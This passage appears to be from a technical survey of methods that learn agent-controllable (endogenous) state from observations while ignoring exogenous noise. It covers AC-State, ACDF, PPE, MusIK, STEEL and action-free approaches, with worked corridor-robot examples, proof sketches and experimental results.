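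Recordings of people are often the easiest data to get, and people react to their surroundings. A driver brakes at a red light and accelerates when it turns green. The light is exogenous because it doesn't change what the pedals do to the car, but it helps to explain which pedal the driver pressed. An inverse model trained on these recordings can therefore predict actions better if its code includes the light. The same is true of a billboard if the driver slows down to read it. Islam and colleagues note that the code must include anything that influences the policy's actions, because the inverse model needs it to predict them.

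This helps in some tasks, such as driving, where a car must respond to traffic lights. But what the encoder keeps then depends on the habits of the people in the recordings.

Very consistent demonstrators cause a different problem. Islam and colleagues prove that if the policy is endogenous and always chooses the same action in the same state, the later image adds nothing to the prediction. The multistep inverse model then does the same as behaviour cloning, which predicts the action from the current image alone. If the person steering the corridor robot always presses right, an encoder that gives every image the same code still allows perfect prediction, but it loses the robot's position. If the person always presses right on green and left on red, the smallest encoder that allows perfect prediction keeps only the colour of the light, which is exogenous, and discards the entire endogenous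 state.

Predicting actions from adjacent images offers some protection. In the corridor, the two buttons always lead to different cells, so the robot's positions before and after a single step determine which button it pressed. The sum then has only one nonzero term, and the policy cancels along with everything else, however strongly it depends on the light. This may help explain why, in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023), models that predicted actions were not misled by the hidden context that influenced the demonstrators' choices.

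The protection against exogenous noise fails when two actions have the same effect. The robot arm in Lamb and colleagues' experiments stays still whether it is commanded to stay or to move into a wall. Its positions before and after the command are identical in both cases, so they can't show which command it received, and anything the operator was reacting to again helps the model predict the command.

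Lee and colleagues also assume an endogenous policy in their analysis of models that infer actions from robot videos. When a person steered the robot, this assumption holds only if nothing exogenous in view affected the person's choices.

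## Predicting actions several steps ahead, and how many steps are needed

One-step prediction is so easy in the corridor that an encoder can get every action right without knowing where the robot is.

### Three codes for six cells

Suppose the encoder outputs the remainder when the cell number is divided by 3. Cells 0 to 5 then have the codes 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. Pressing right raises the code by one, with 0 following 2, and pressing left lowers it by one, with 2 following 0. The code stays the same only at the end walls, at 0 when the robot presses left in cell 0 and at 2 when it presses right in cell 5. Each of the eight possible pairs of successive codes corresponds to exactly one button, so the inverse model never makes a mistake.

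But cells 0 and 3 share a code, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. A robot that earns its reward in cell 5 cannot distinguish it from cell 2. It cannot plan a route either, because pressing left in a cell with code 0 sometimes leads to code 0 and sometimes to code 2.

A rule that prefers fewer codes will pick this encoder. Neighbouring cells need different codes, because otherwise a move from one to the other would look the same as the move back. Cells two apart also need different codes, because otherwise moving left and moving right from the cell between them would look the same. Any three successive cells therefore need three different codes, and if the encoder uses only three codes, those of the first three cells determine all the others.

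Lamb and colleagues illustrate the problem with six states in a ring, where opposite states can share a code without making one-step prediction less accurate. In their robot experiment, a one-step model made the same kind of error, merging distant positions of the arm.

### Looking two and three steps ahead

Suppose the robot starts in cell 0 and makes three random button presses. Only one of the eight possible sequences, right three times, takes it to cell 3, so if it ends there, it must have pressed right first. Three sequences take it back to cell 0, and two of those begin with left, so if it ends there, it pressed left first with probability 2/3. An encoder that gives cells 0 and 3 the same code cannot produce both answers, so its penalty is higher than it needs to be.

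Two steps are enough to separate this pair of cells if the robot starts in cell 1. Pressing left twice takes it to cell 0, where the wall stops the second move, and pressing right twice takes it to cell 3. Similarly, two steps from cell 4 separate cells 2 and 5. Cells 1 and 4 need three steps, because the robot cannot reach both from any one cell in two. Starting from cell 1, it returns there in three steps only by pressing left, left, right, and reaches cell 4 only by pressing right three times.

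The table shows the smallest encoder that predicts the first of a series of random presses as well as the full image does.

| Most steps ahead in training | Codes needed | Cells that share a code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 and 4 |
| 3 or more | 6 | none |

### The AC-State objective

Lamb and colleagues turned this idea into a method called AC-State, for Agent Control-Endogenous State. It uses the prediction penalty from the previous section. Training picks a random step t and a random number k from 1 to K, the horizon. The inverse model then predicts the action a_t from f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}) and k. The encoder should make the average penalty as small as possible. Several encoders will do this equally well, and the method should choose the one with the fewest codes.

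The model predicts only the first of the k actions. The agent's later actions affect the probabilities, as in the examples above, but they need not follow any particular plan. Random presses work if they reach every state often enough.

Without the preference for few codes, an identity encoder, which passes on the image unchanged, would predict actions as well as any other encoder. In the corridor with its screen, light and person, it uses 72,000 codes, although six are enough.

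Training every possible encoder and then counting codes would be impractical, so Lamb and colleagues use a bottleneck made of two standard components. The first is a variational bottleneck, which adds random noise to the encoder's output and penalizes the information about the image that remains. The second is vector quantization, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest vector in a codebook, a fixed-size list of learned vectors. The inverse model receives only that vector, so the number of codes cannot exceed the size of the codebook. Lamb and colleagues found that the variational component made it easier to learn a small set of discrete codes.

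Training then minimizes the sum of the prediction penalty and the bottleneck penalties. This only approximates the original rule, because minimizing a sum can sacrifice accuracy to use fewer codes, which the original rule never does. Lamb and colleagues report that they did not need to adjust the weights of the terms.

In theory the codebook should be as small as possible, but in practice training works better when there is room for a few duplicate codes. In a maze with 68 states, their learned transitions had an error of 8.7 per cent with 60 codes, 4.4 per cent with 70 and zero with 80. Levine and colleagues trained AC-State on a similar maze with a horizon of three steps. One run in ten succeeded with 68 codes, eight in ten with 78, and all ten with 98.

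### The theorem and its induction

The previous section showed that the endogenous state is enough for the best possible prediction. Lamb and colleagues also set out to prove that nothing coarser is enough. They call a partition consistent if states that share a code always have the same predictions. Their theorem states that no partition coarser than the endogenous states is consistent when the horizon equals the diameter D, the greatest distance in steps between any two states. It assumes deterministic endogenous transitions, a finite diameter, and an endogenous policy that tries every action in every state.

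The proof shows by induction on the number of steps h that if the agent can reach two different states u and v from the same state s in exactly h steps, then u and v need different codes.

For h = 1, different actions must have led to u and v, because the transitions are deterministic. The action that led to u has positive probability if the agent ended in u and zero probability if it ended in v, so a model given the same code for u and v cannot predict both probabilities correctly.

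Now suppose the claim holds for h steps, and let the agent reach u and v from s in h + 1 steps. Consider the states it can be in after its first action.

- If u and v are both reachable in h more steps from each of these states, pick any one of them. The claim for h steps, applied from there, shows that u and v need different codes.
- Otherwise there is a first action after which the agent can still reach one of them, say u, but not v. That action has a positive probability if the agent ended in u and zero probability if it ended in v, so again they need different codes.

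Cells 0 and 3 are an example of the second case. If the robot starts in cell 0 and presses left first, it can still be in cell 0 after three steps, but it can't be in cell 3.

To finish, the proof needs some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. Lamb and colleagues use the diameter D, reasoning that every state is reachable from every other in D steps. But the diameter only guarantees that the agent can get there in *at most* D steps. The induction is about states reachable in *exactly* the same number of steps, and a state reachable within D steps may not be reachable in exactly D.

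### When the diameter is too short

Levine and colleagues give a counterexample with four states, a, b, c and d. The agent has a real choice only in a, where one action starts a loop of three steps back to a and the other a loop of two steps. In the other states both actions have the same effect. The diameter is 3. Starting from a, the agent can be in these states:

| Steps after a | Possible states |
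|---|---|
| 1 | b, d |
| 2 | a, c |
| 3 | a, b, d |
| 4 | a, b, c, d |

With a horizon of three steps, the agent can be in c only after two steps and in d only after one or three. The inverse model takes the number of steps k as input, so it never needs the code to distinguish c from d. AC-State will therefore merge them, although the agent can choose whether to be in c or d four steps after a.

The number of steps needed depends on what Levine and colleagues call the witness distance of two states, which is the smallest k for which some third state, the witness, leads to both in exactly k steps. In the example, the witness distance of c and d is 4, with a as the witness. When k equals the witness distance, no first action from the witness can lead to both states, because the state just after that action would then be a witness one step closer. The first action therefore always differs between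 the two outcomes, so the codes must differ too. In the corridor, the largest witness distance is 3, although the diameter is 5, so the table stops changing at three steps.

Levine and colleagues prove that the witness distance, if finite, is at most 2D² + D, where D is the diameter. For D = 3, this bound is 21. In the proof, suppose the lengths of the loops through a state have no common factor. Then there are loops of at most 2D + 1 steps with the same property, and the shortest of them takes at most D + 1 steps. By a theorem of Issai Schur, the agent can combine these loops to return to the state after any number of steps from 2D² upwards. It can therefore loop for as many steps as it needs to, then reach the second state in at most D more.

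In the four-state example, one loop takes two steps and the other takes three. In four steps, the agent can go round the short loop and then take two steps to c, or go round the long loop and then take one step to d.

Levine and colleagues show that the bound cannot shrink by more than a constant factor. They use a ring of q states with a shortcut at one of them, so that a lap takes either q or p steps, where p and q are nearby primes. The agent's position after k steps depends on how many short laps it has made. Some pairs of states can be reached in the same number of steps only if the two paths' numbers of short laps differ by about q/2, which takes roughly p × q/2 steps. With p = 11 and q = 13, the diameter is 12, but AC-State fails with any horizon up to 55. For large diameters D in this family, the necessary horizon grows like D²/2.

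### Worlds that run in cycles

No horizon is long enough when the dynamics are periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only after a number of steps divisible by some integer greater than one. The states fall into classes that the agent visits in a fixed order, whatever actions it takes. Two states in different classes can never be reached from the same start in the same number of steps, so their witness distance is infinite.

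In Lamb and colleagues' ring of six states, every move changes an even position to an odd one or the reverse. Opposite positions, such as 0 and 3, therefore have no witness, and the multistep model merges them just as the one-step model does. Whether this is an error depends on what counts as endogenous. A position is determined by its remainder after division by 3, which the agent controls, and by whether it is even or odd, which alternates whatever the agent does. The alternation therefore counts as exogenous, and the three merged codes are a correct endogenous state. An agent rewarded only in position 0 would still need to keep track of whether its position is even or odd.

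In another example by Levine and colleagues, the merger is plainly wrong. From state a, one action leads through b and c back to a, and the other leads through d and e back to a. The action taken in a is predictable only one or two steps later, because after three steps the agent is back in a either way. Predicting that action requires only distinguishing the two loops, so AC-State merges b with c and d with e. But b leads to c and c leads to a, so a planner that uses the same code for b and c can't predict where a sequence of actions will end.

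Levine and colleagues propose a repair that they call ACDF, for AC-State + D′ + Forward. D′ is an upper limit on the largest finite witness distance, and it replaces D as the horizon. "Forward" refers to a second model, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Its penalty is

−log P(f(x_{t+1}) | f(x_t), a_t)

This penalty can reach zero only if transitions between codes are deterministic. Merging b and c violates that condition, while the three codes for the ring satisfy it. The method still needs the inverse model to rule out giving every image the same code. Levine and colleagues prove that, given enough data collected under an endogenous policy, any encoder that minimizes both penalties is a valid endogenous encoder, and that no valid encoder has fewer codes than the smallest of these.

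The corridor with the door on a timer shows what the forward model adds. If the robot presses buttons at random and the horizon is two steps, an encoder that outputs only the cell predicts the first press as well as one that also outputs whether the door is open. But the forward model needs the door's state to predict where pressing right in cell 2 will take the robot.

In the plain corridor, the forward model even makes longer horizons unnecessary. Assume that transitions between codes are deterministic, and suppose two cells share a code. If the robot presses left the same number of times from each cell, it must reach the same code in both cases. After some number of presses, it is in cell 0 in one case and cell 1 in the other. But one-step prediction requires different codes for these two cells, so no two cells can share a code.

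### Tests with small tables and with images

Levine and colleagues first compared the methods in worlds with ten observations. These worlds are small enough to check every possible grouping of the observations, so limited data was the only source of error. One world has loops of five and three steps and a diameter of four. There, AC-State never found the smallest correct encoder with a horizon of six steps or fewer. With a horizon of seven, it found that encoder in 96 per cent of 50 runs after 3,200 steps of experience. ACDF found it every time after 200 steps of experience, even when it looked only one step ahead.

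The forward model does not always remove the need for a long horizon. Levine and colleagues constructed a family of worlds in which ACDF needs a horizon of about D²/4. In one with ten states and a diameter D of 9, given 16,000 steps of experience, ACDF needed a horizon of at least 13 steps to succeed reliably, and AC-State needed at least 22.

Setting the horizon far too high as a precaution hurts performance. In the same world, AC-State's success rate was 98 per cent with a horizon of 22 but 30 per cent with a horizon of 30. The first action's influence fades as the number of steps grows, so more of the training examples carry little information about the state, and the method needs more data to find the differences that matter.

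They then trained neural networks on images that each show nine mazes, only one of which the agent controls. The baseline maze has four rooms. The second maze is a track of 40 states with a period of ten steps. The agent moves along it whichever action it takes, except that at every fifth state one of its two actions makes it jump. The training data for each maze were 5,000 random actions. To test a run, the agent used the learned codes to plan a route and then followed it without looking again. The run counted as a success if the agent reached its goal in at least 98 per cent of 1,000 attempts. After tuning the settings on other runs, Levine and colleagues trained each method 20 times on each maze.

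| Method | Baseline maze | Periodic maze |
|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| ACDF | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In ACDF's one failure, its plans still reached the goal in 97.5 per cent of attempts, while in AC-State's failures they did so in between 19 and 75 per cent. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same network. However, Levine and colleagues warn that this network, which came from Lamb and colleagues' code, seems especially good at ignoring the other mazes, so the results may not carry over to other images.

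The horizon that worked was also shorter than the theory suggests. The largest finite witness distance in the periodic maze is 10, so the proof requires a horizon of at least ten steps. During tuning, ACDF failed in every run with a horizon of five or ten, and succeeded in every run with a horizon of one and a codebook of at least 80 entries. The experiment therefore supports adding a forward model but provides no evidence for the longer horizon.

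### One place to stand still

Levine and colleagues call the worlds in which AC-State fails "edge cases". If even one endogenous state has an action that leaves the agent where it is, a horizon of K = D is enough. That state can serve as a witness for any pair, because the agent can wait there before taking the shorter route. Both journeys then take as long as the longer route, which is at most D steps.

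The corridor meets this condition because the robot can stay in cell 0 by pressing left. For cells 0 and 3, it starts in cell 0 and either presses right three times or waits against the wall for three steps. The same argument covers the most distant pair, cells 0 and 5, in five steps, which is the diameter, though starting from cell 2 takes only three. The gap in Lamb and colleagues' proof doesn't affect their robot arm either, because the arm has a command to stay still. Some systems can't stay still, such as an aircraft in flight.

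Levine and colleagues considered creating artificial waiting steps by duplicating some images in the training data, but rejected the idea because a duplicated image freezes the background as well as the agent. The background then seems to respond to an action, so training encourages the encoder to record it. Giving the model only an upper limit on k, rather than k itself, has a similar effect, because a background that changes in a regular way reveals the true number of steps.

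### Predicting the whole sequence of actions

Levine and colleagues also tested predicting all the actions between two images, which might teach the model more and would avoid the forward model, whose targets keep changing as the encoder learns. This solves the example with two loops of three steps, but they found a world with six states and three actions in which it still merges two different states. When the agent ends in either of these states, only its last action is predictable, and that action is the same for both. When it starts in one of them and ends elsewhere, the final state and the number of steps are enough to tell which one it started in.

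The idea works under the stronger condition that the model can reconstruct all H actions exactly from the first and last codes. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove this for linear systems with continuous states and actions, such as positions and forces. They show that the encoder must then keep every direction of the state space that the actions can reach within H steps. Otherwise, two action sequences from the same start could lead to different states with the same code, and the model would give the same answer for both and be wrong for at least one.

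The number of steps also matters for a cart on a track. At each step, its position increases by its velocity, and its velocity increases by the agent's push. A one-step model can calculate the push as the change in velocity, so the encoder can drop the position. Over two steps, the first push equals the final position minus the starting position minus twice the starting velocity. If the cart starts at position 0 with velocity 1 and receives a push of 3, it is at position 1 after one step and position 5 after two, and 5 − 0 − 2 = 3. To reconstruct both pushes, the encoder has to keep both the position and the velocity.

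However, exact reconstruction becomes impossible if the sequence is too long. Many different series of three pushes take the cart to the same final position and velocity, so no model can tell which series occurred. The corridor has this problem after two steps, because left then right and right then left both bring a robot that starts in cell 2 back to cell 2. The theorem therefore does not apply to the corridor. The useful requirement there is AC-State's weaker one, that the model predict the right probabilities for the first action.

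Toso and colleagues study unstable systems, which need constant correction. They prove that a model trained to predict its own next code, with a second term to keep the codes spread out, can reach the lowest possible loss while dropping every unstable direction. In a simplified model of a pole balanced on a cart, a controller that used such codes failed to keep the system stable, but it succeeded when the training also included action reconstruction.

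In other continuous systems, one step has been enough in practice without any guarantee. *Sensorimotor World Models* uses a method that resembles ACDF with a horizon of one, and the theorems for finite worlds do not apply to it, as the paper's appendix notes. In its simplest test, each action shifts a dot across an image. Away from the edges, a code that wrapped around, like the remainders in the corridor, would satisfy both models. The trained encoder instead arranged the dot's positions in a nearly square grid, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Neural networks that learn from images tend to give similar images similar codes, which may keep them from merging distant states, as the one-step objective would allow.

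## Proved guarantees and the assumptions they rest on

The theorems about AC-State and ACDF describe which encoder is best once the agent has unlimited data, but they don't bound how long the agent must act before its encoder is reliable. Efroni and colleagues had already proved such a bound for Predictive Path Elimination (PPE). This algorithm also predicts the agent's actions from later images, but it chooses which actions the agent tries as well.

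### Predictive Path Elimination

PPE learns in episodes that always start in the same endogenous state. Its goal is to find a policy cover. A policy cover for step h is a set of policies such that, for every latent state, at least one policy reaches that state at step h with the highest probability any policy can achieve. An α-policy cover may fall short of that probability by up to α. An agent with a cover can visit every reachable latent state, so it can later learn to maximize whatever reward it receives.

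The corridor has 72,000 latent states because the latent state includes the exogenous part. Efroni and colleagues prove that one policy per endogenous state is enough to cover them all. The robot can't affect the light, so the policy most likely to reach cell 3 is also the most likely to reach it under a green light.

PPE builds a cover for each step out of fixed sequences of actions:

1. It extends every sequence kept from the previous step by every possible action.
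2. It runs many episodes, each time following one of the extended sequences at random, and records the final image.
3. It trains a classifier that takes this image and outputs, for each sequence, the probability that the agent followed it.
4. It compares the sequences in pairs. If the classifier's outputs for two sequences are almost the same on every image, it drops one of the two.

Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 0. After one press, the sequences left (L) and right (R) lead to different cells, so PPE keeps both. It then extends each by one press, which gives four sequences of two presses. The table shows the output of a perfect classifier for an image from each cell.

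| Sequence | Final cell | Output for cell 0 | Output for cell 1 | Output for cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| LR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| RR | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs for LL and RL never differ, so PPE drops RL. The outputs for LL and LR differ by 1/2 on images of cell 0, which make up half the data, and by 1 on images of cell 1, which make up a quarter, so the average difference is 1/2. For two sequences that reach different states, the average difference is always 2 divided by the number of candidates. PPE merges a pair only if its estimate of this difference is at most 5/8 divided by the number of candidates, here about 0.16. With merging, PPE never keeps more than six sequences or tests more than twelve, compared with the 524,288 there would otherwise be after 19 presses.

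The screen does not affect the classifier's ideal outputs, because the exogenous factor cancels as in the earlier derivation. Efroni and colleagues stress that this step of the proof works for fixed action sequences but not for arbitrary policies.

PPE also uses the mergers to map the transitions between states. Because the action sequence RL ended in the same place as LL, PPE can record that pressing left in the state reached by R leads to the state reached by LL. Its encoder assigns each image to the first of the sequences to which the classifier gives the highest probability.

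### How many episodes PPE needs

Let S be the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, F the set of candidate classifiers and δ the accepted risk of failure. Efroni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PPE finds a cover of at most S sequences for every step after a number of episodes of the order of

S² × A² × H × ln(|F| × S × A × H / δ)

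Neither the number of possible images nor the number of exogenous states appears in this expression. They can matter indirectly, because F must contain the perfect classifier for every set of sequences that PPE might test, and cluttered images may require a richer F. The logarithm keeps this effect small, since making F a million times larger adds only about 14 to the last factor.

The pseudocode specifies the number of episodes exactly. For 20 steps in the corridor, a million candidate classifiers and a 5 per cent risk of failure, it is about 800,000, which would take about half a year at one press per second. This figure is a worst-case guarantee and does not depend on how many different frames the screen can show.

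The proof also needs the near-determinism condition described earlier, for both the starting state and the transitions. The deviation η can be at most 1/(4SH), which is 1/480 in the corridor with 20 steps. A robot that sometimes slips and stays where it is may do so at most about once in 960 presses, or once in 50 episodes. The cover that PPE finds may then fall short of the best probabilities by up to η × H, which is about 4 per cent.

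### A combination lock and a grid world

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated combination lock with ten actions. At each step, the agent is in one of two good states or a bad state. Each good state has one correct action, which leads to a good state at the next step. Every other action leads to the bad state, which the agent cannot leave. The agent gets the full reward only at the end of one particular path, so random actions reach it once in 100,000 tries on a 5-step lock and once in 10⁴⁰ on a 40-step lock. The observation mixes the state with a row of random bits, each flipping with probability 0.1 at every step.

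A method counted as solving a lock if its average return came within half of the best possible within 500,000 episodes, taking the median of five runs. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy directly from rewards, did not solve even the 5-step lock. With RND, a bonus for observations that are new to the agent, PPO solved the 5- and 10-step locks but not the 20-step one. Homer, which uses contrastive learning, a variant with a one-step inverse model, and a method based on bisimulation all failed at every length.

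PPE succeeds because it merges the failed sequences, which all end in the same bad state. At most three sequences remain after each step, so PPE has only thirty candidates to test at the next one. Bisimulation has almost no rewards to learn from.

A separate test of the encoders helps explain the other failures. Homer identified the states well without the random bits, but its accuracy dropped sharply when 100 were added. The one-step inverse model lost little accuracy with the bits but had trouble telling apart two good states at the third step. One of these states can be reached only from the first good state at the second step, and the other only from the second good state. The image from the second step therefore already shows which action was correct, and the image from the third step only has to show whether the agent took it. Looking back two steps, to the start that leads to both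 states, removes the ambiguity. Efroni and colleagues call this failure under-abstraction, but by their own definition it is over-abstraction.

The second test was a grid of 7 × 7 squares with walls, lava and a goal. The agent's position and direction give at most 196 endogenous states. The agent sees a 56 × 56 pixel image with five coloured ellipses drifting over it at random. After 200,000 episodes per step, PPE no longer merged any sequences that led to different states. After 500,000, it failed to merge 56 pairs that led to the same state, out of about 200,000 pairs compared. Despite these duplicates, the agent reached the best possible return by planning with the learned map. Homer's encoder did no better than random guessing.

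Both tests meet PPE's assumptions, since the worlds are small and deterministic and every episode starts from the same place. They show that PPE works under those assumptions, but not how well it works when the assumptions don't hold.

### Random endogenous dynamics

PPE relies on each action sequence leading to one state. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a harder combination lock, in which a correct action leads at random to one of two good states, each with its own correct next action. Where these two actions differ, a fixed action sequence can be right only half the time. After ten such steps, even the best sequence has only about one chance in a thousand of having kept the agent in a good state. The agent therefore has to choose its actions based on its current state.

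The MusIK algorithm learns policies that respond to images. To build policies that reach the states at step h, it starts at step h − 1 and works backwards. At an earlier step t, the agent takes a random action and then follows a randomly chosen policy from those already built for the remaining steps. An inverse model receives codes of the images at steps t and h, and predicts both the action and the policy that followed. Because the agent chose both uniformly at random, Bayes' rule implies that the pair most likely to have preceded arrival in a state is also the pair most likely to lead there. The new policy for step t chooses that pair.

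Mhammedi and colleagues prove that MusIK needs a number of episodes of the order of

A² × S¹⁰ × H⁴ × (A × S³ + ln(|Φ| × H² / δ)) / ε²

leaving out logarithmic factors, where Φ is the set of candidate encoders and must contain the correct one. Its covers are weaker than PPE's. For every state that some policy reaches with probability at least ε, one policy in the cover reaches it with at least a quarter of the highest possible probability. The dependence on ε is the best possible, but doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by at least 1,024. Mhammedi and colleagues consider the dependence on S, A and H loose. On a lock with 100 steps, MusIK needed almost three times fewer episodes than Homer and another algorithm with proved guarantees, whose results came from an earlier publication.

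However, this guarantee is for block MDPs without an exogenous state, so any noise that persists over time has to count as part of S. In the corridor, this makes S 12,000 times larger, which multiplies the bound by at least 6 × 10⁴⁰. Mhammedi and colleagues leave exogenous noise to future work.

An earlier paper, *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proves a guarantee that allows both random endogenous dynamics and lasting exogenous noise. The guarantee depends on coverability, the smallest number C for which, at each step, one fixed distribution gives every observation-action pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy can give it. In an Ex-BMDP, C is at most S × A, because no policy can change how likely the exogenous states are. In the corridor, C is at most 12, even though there are 144,000 state-action pairs.

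The guarantee relies on an assumption called completeness. The agent chooses among candidate value functions, which estimate the future return from each observation and action. If we use any candidate as the estimate for one step and calculate the values one step earlier from it, the result must also be a candidate. Adding candidates does not necessarily help, because the values calculated from each new one must also be among the candidates.

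Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, assume a simulator instead of completeness. During training, the agent may return to any state it has already seen, so it can repeat an action there many times and estimate the average outcome directly. The candidates need only include the optimal value function, and the number of episodes is polynomial in C and 1/ε. The finished policy does not need the simulator.

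This guarantee covers Ex-BMDPs in their most general form, but the algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. Mhammedi and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, but for Ex-BMDPs it requires weakly correlated exogenous noise and further conditions on the value functions. Returning to an earlier state also means restoring the exogenous part, including the video frame, the light and the person, which is possible in a game emulator but not for a robot in a real corridor.

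### One run without resets

Even PPE's simpler kind of reset may require someone to carry the robot back to cell 0 after every episode. AC-State and ACDF learn from a single uninterrupted run, but have no bound on how long that run must be. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* gives such a bound for an algorithm called STEEL.

Instead of resetting the robot, STEEL has it repeat a fixed list of actions, which in a deterministic world must eventually lead to a cycle. For example, a robot that starts in cell 3 and keeps pressing left then right alternates between cells 2 and 3. The robot can therefore collect many images of the same state without knowing in advance which state it is. STEEL chooses each new list to include at least one transition it has not yet learned. In a small example with six states and four moves, it needed twelve such cycles to discover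 all the transitions.

The images collected in a loop are useful only if their backgrounds vary, so the robot also has to wait for the background to change. The waiting time depends on the mixing time t, which is the number of steps after which the exogenous state has nearly forgotten where it started. More exactly, the probability of any set of exogenous states must then be within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. The number of steps STEEL needs is of the order of

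N × D × S² × A × ln(|F|/δ) + S × A × t × ln(N × |F|/δ) + (S² × D/ε) × ln(|F|/δ) + (S × t/ε) × ln(|F|/δ)

leaving out some logarithmic factors. N is a known upper limit on the number of endogenous states, D is the diameter, t is a known upper limit on the mixing time, and ε is the largest acceptable share of misclassified images for any state. The learned transitions are exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires deterministic endogenous transitions, a route from every endogenous state to every other, and a set F that contains, for each state, a classifier that separates it from all the others.

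The corridor's screen breaks one of these conditions. If a video loops through 1,000 frames, the first frame determines every later one, so the mixing time is infinite, however short the loop. If the video instead jumps to a random frame with probability 0.01 at each step, the mixing time is only 138 steps. The proof therefore does not cover perfectly regular backgrounds, but it covers complicated ones if they are irregular enough.

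STEEL relaxes the assumption that both the endogenous and the exogenous state can be recognized from each image, and requires this only of the endogenous state. This allows for a television that the robot can switch on and off, with a programme that continues unseen while the set is off. The original Ex-BMDP excludes this case. The evidence that STEEL works in practice is limited to two toy problems.

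### States that one image does not reveal

A single image often does not reveal the endogenous state either. With the slow door timer described earlier, eleven successive images always include a change, so they are enough to predict when the door will next move.

*Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* (Wu, Evans and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the endogenous state can be worked out from the last m observations and actions, and also from the next n. It also assumes that the endogenous transitions are deterministic and the diameter is finite.

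Giving the encoder the agent's whole history defeats the purpose of looking several steps ahead. The history up to the later moment includes the image taken just after the action, so the model can work out the action from that image, store it and output it later. The task then reduces to one-step prediction. If the history also lists the actions, the answer is already in the input, and the encoding need not contain any information about the state. Limiting the history to the last m steps causes the same problem whenever the two moments are at most m steps apart. Wu and colleagues construct an environment in which these short gaps are the ones needed to tell the states apart.

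Wu and colleagues use two encoders, one that reads a window before the earlier moment and one that reads a window after the later moment. The windows never overlap, so the action stays hidden. The ideal prediction then depends only on the two endogenous states, and the proof for AC-State applies. After training, the agent uses only the first encoder, because the second needs future observations. Wu and colleagues prove that the method finds the endogenous state given unlimited data, but give no convergence rate.

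In simulated mazes with background noise, the agent controlled its acceleration, and single images did not show its speed. Some mazes also had curtains that hid part of the scene. The table gives the percentage error in estimating the state.

| What the encoders read | No curtain | Three curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | 47.6 | 52.7 |
| Whole history, images only | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| Whole history with actions | 18.8 | 18.9 |
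| Recent past at both moments, images only | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Recent past at both moments, with actions | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Past and future windows, images only | 10.1 | 14.7 |
| Past and future windows, with actions | 6.1 | 7.4 |

Access to past actions helped when the later window could not include the action the model had to predict, and hurt when it could. The method with the proved guarantee did not beat the simpler one that reads the recent past at both moments, so the failure constructed for the simpler method may be rare. The mazes also violated the assumption that future observations reveal the current state, because an agent that hits a wall loses all its speed and no later image shows how fast it was going.

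Wu and colleagues also tested control from recorded images in which a 16 × 16 pixel patch was hidden, and sometimes two of every three stacked frames were blank. The method with past and future windows beat earlier methods on almost all tasks, but these recordings contained no exogenous noise.

### Videos without action labels

All the methods described so far need a record of the agent's actions, which most videos lack. Misra and colleagues proved that learning the endogenous state efficiently from videos without this record is impossible in general.

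*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) gets around this by using videos of two agents that behave differently in the same environment. Only what the agents control will then change differently between the two sets of videos.

Suppose a single step leads to either a left or a right cell. Agent A goes right 70 per cent of the time, and agent B 40 per cent. If we train a classifier to predict which agent a given image comes from, it does best by answering A for every image of the right cell and B for every image of the left cell. The background doesn't help, because it is the same for both agents. The classifier is correct 65 per cent of the time, but its answers identify the cell perfectly. The full algorithm, CRAFT, extends this to longer episodes by grouping pairs of successive images according to how likely each agent is to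 have produced them.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The endogenous transitions are deterministic, and every episode starts in the same endogenous state.
- Every possible transition occurs in at least a known minimum share of the videos, and each agent contributes at least a known share of its examples.
- For any state and any two states that can follow it, the odds of going to one rather than the other differ between the agents by a factor of at least e^α, where α is a known positive number. In the example, the odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 6, which differ by a factor of 3.5.
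- The agents' behaviour does not depend on the exogenous noise, and the noise follows the same probabilities in both sets of videos.

The amount of video needed depends on the number of endogenous states, how well the videos cover them, and the logarithm of the number of candidate encoders, but not explicitly on the number of exogenous states. Levine and colleagues have tested CRAFT only on a toy problem. If agent A had worked by day and agent B by night, the classifier could tell their videos apart by brightness and ignore the cell.

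Robotics researchers more often use latent actions, which are codes for the change between two video frames, to replace missing action labels when training other models. Lee and colleagues proved that these codes pick up the background of the later frame. Their proof assumes linear models, an endogenous policy, deterministic endogenous transitions, a change between frames that is the sum of the action's effect and exogenous noise, and noise that varies in every direction of the observation space. The result holds even for the best solution, so more video does not help.

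They also tested an existing model on real robot videos, each paired with an altered version in which a different simulated robot made the same movement. They computed the code from the original first frame and the altered second frame, then had the model predict what follows the original first frame. The prediction resembled the altered second frame, whereas a code for the movement alone would have produced the original robot in its new position. Measured against the original second frame, the prediction's quality was 7.3 decibels lower than in ordinary reconstruction, which means more than five times the squared error. Measured against the altered frame, it was only 1.9 decibels lower.

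Lee and colleagues analyse three remedies:

- **Use a less sensitive vision model.** If the input to the method changes little when the background changes, there is less noise for the code to absorb.
- **Reconstruct across backgrounds.** If the same movement appears in front of two backgrounds, the code from one version can be trained to reconstruct the other. In the linear case, this favours the changes that both versions share.
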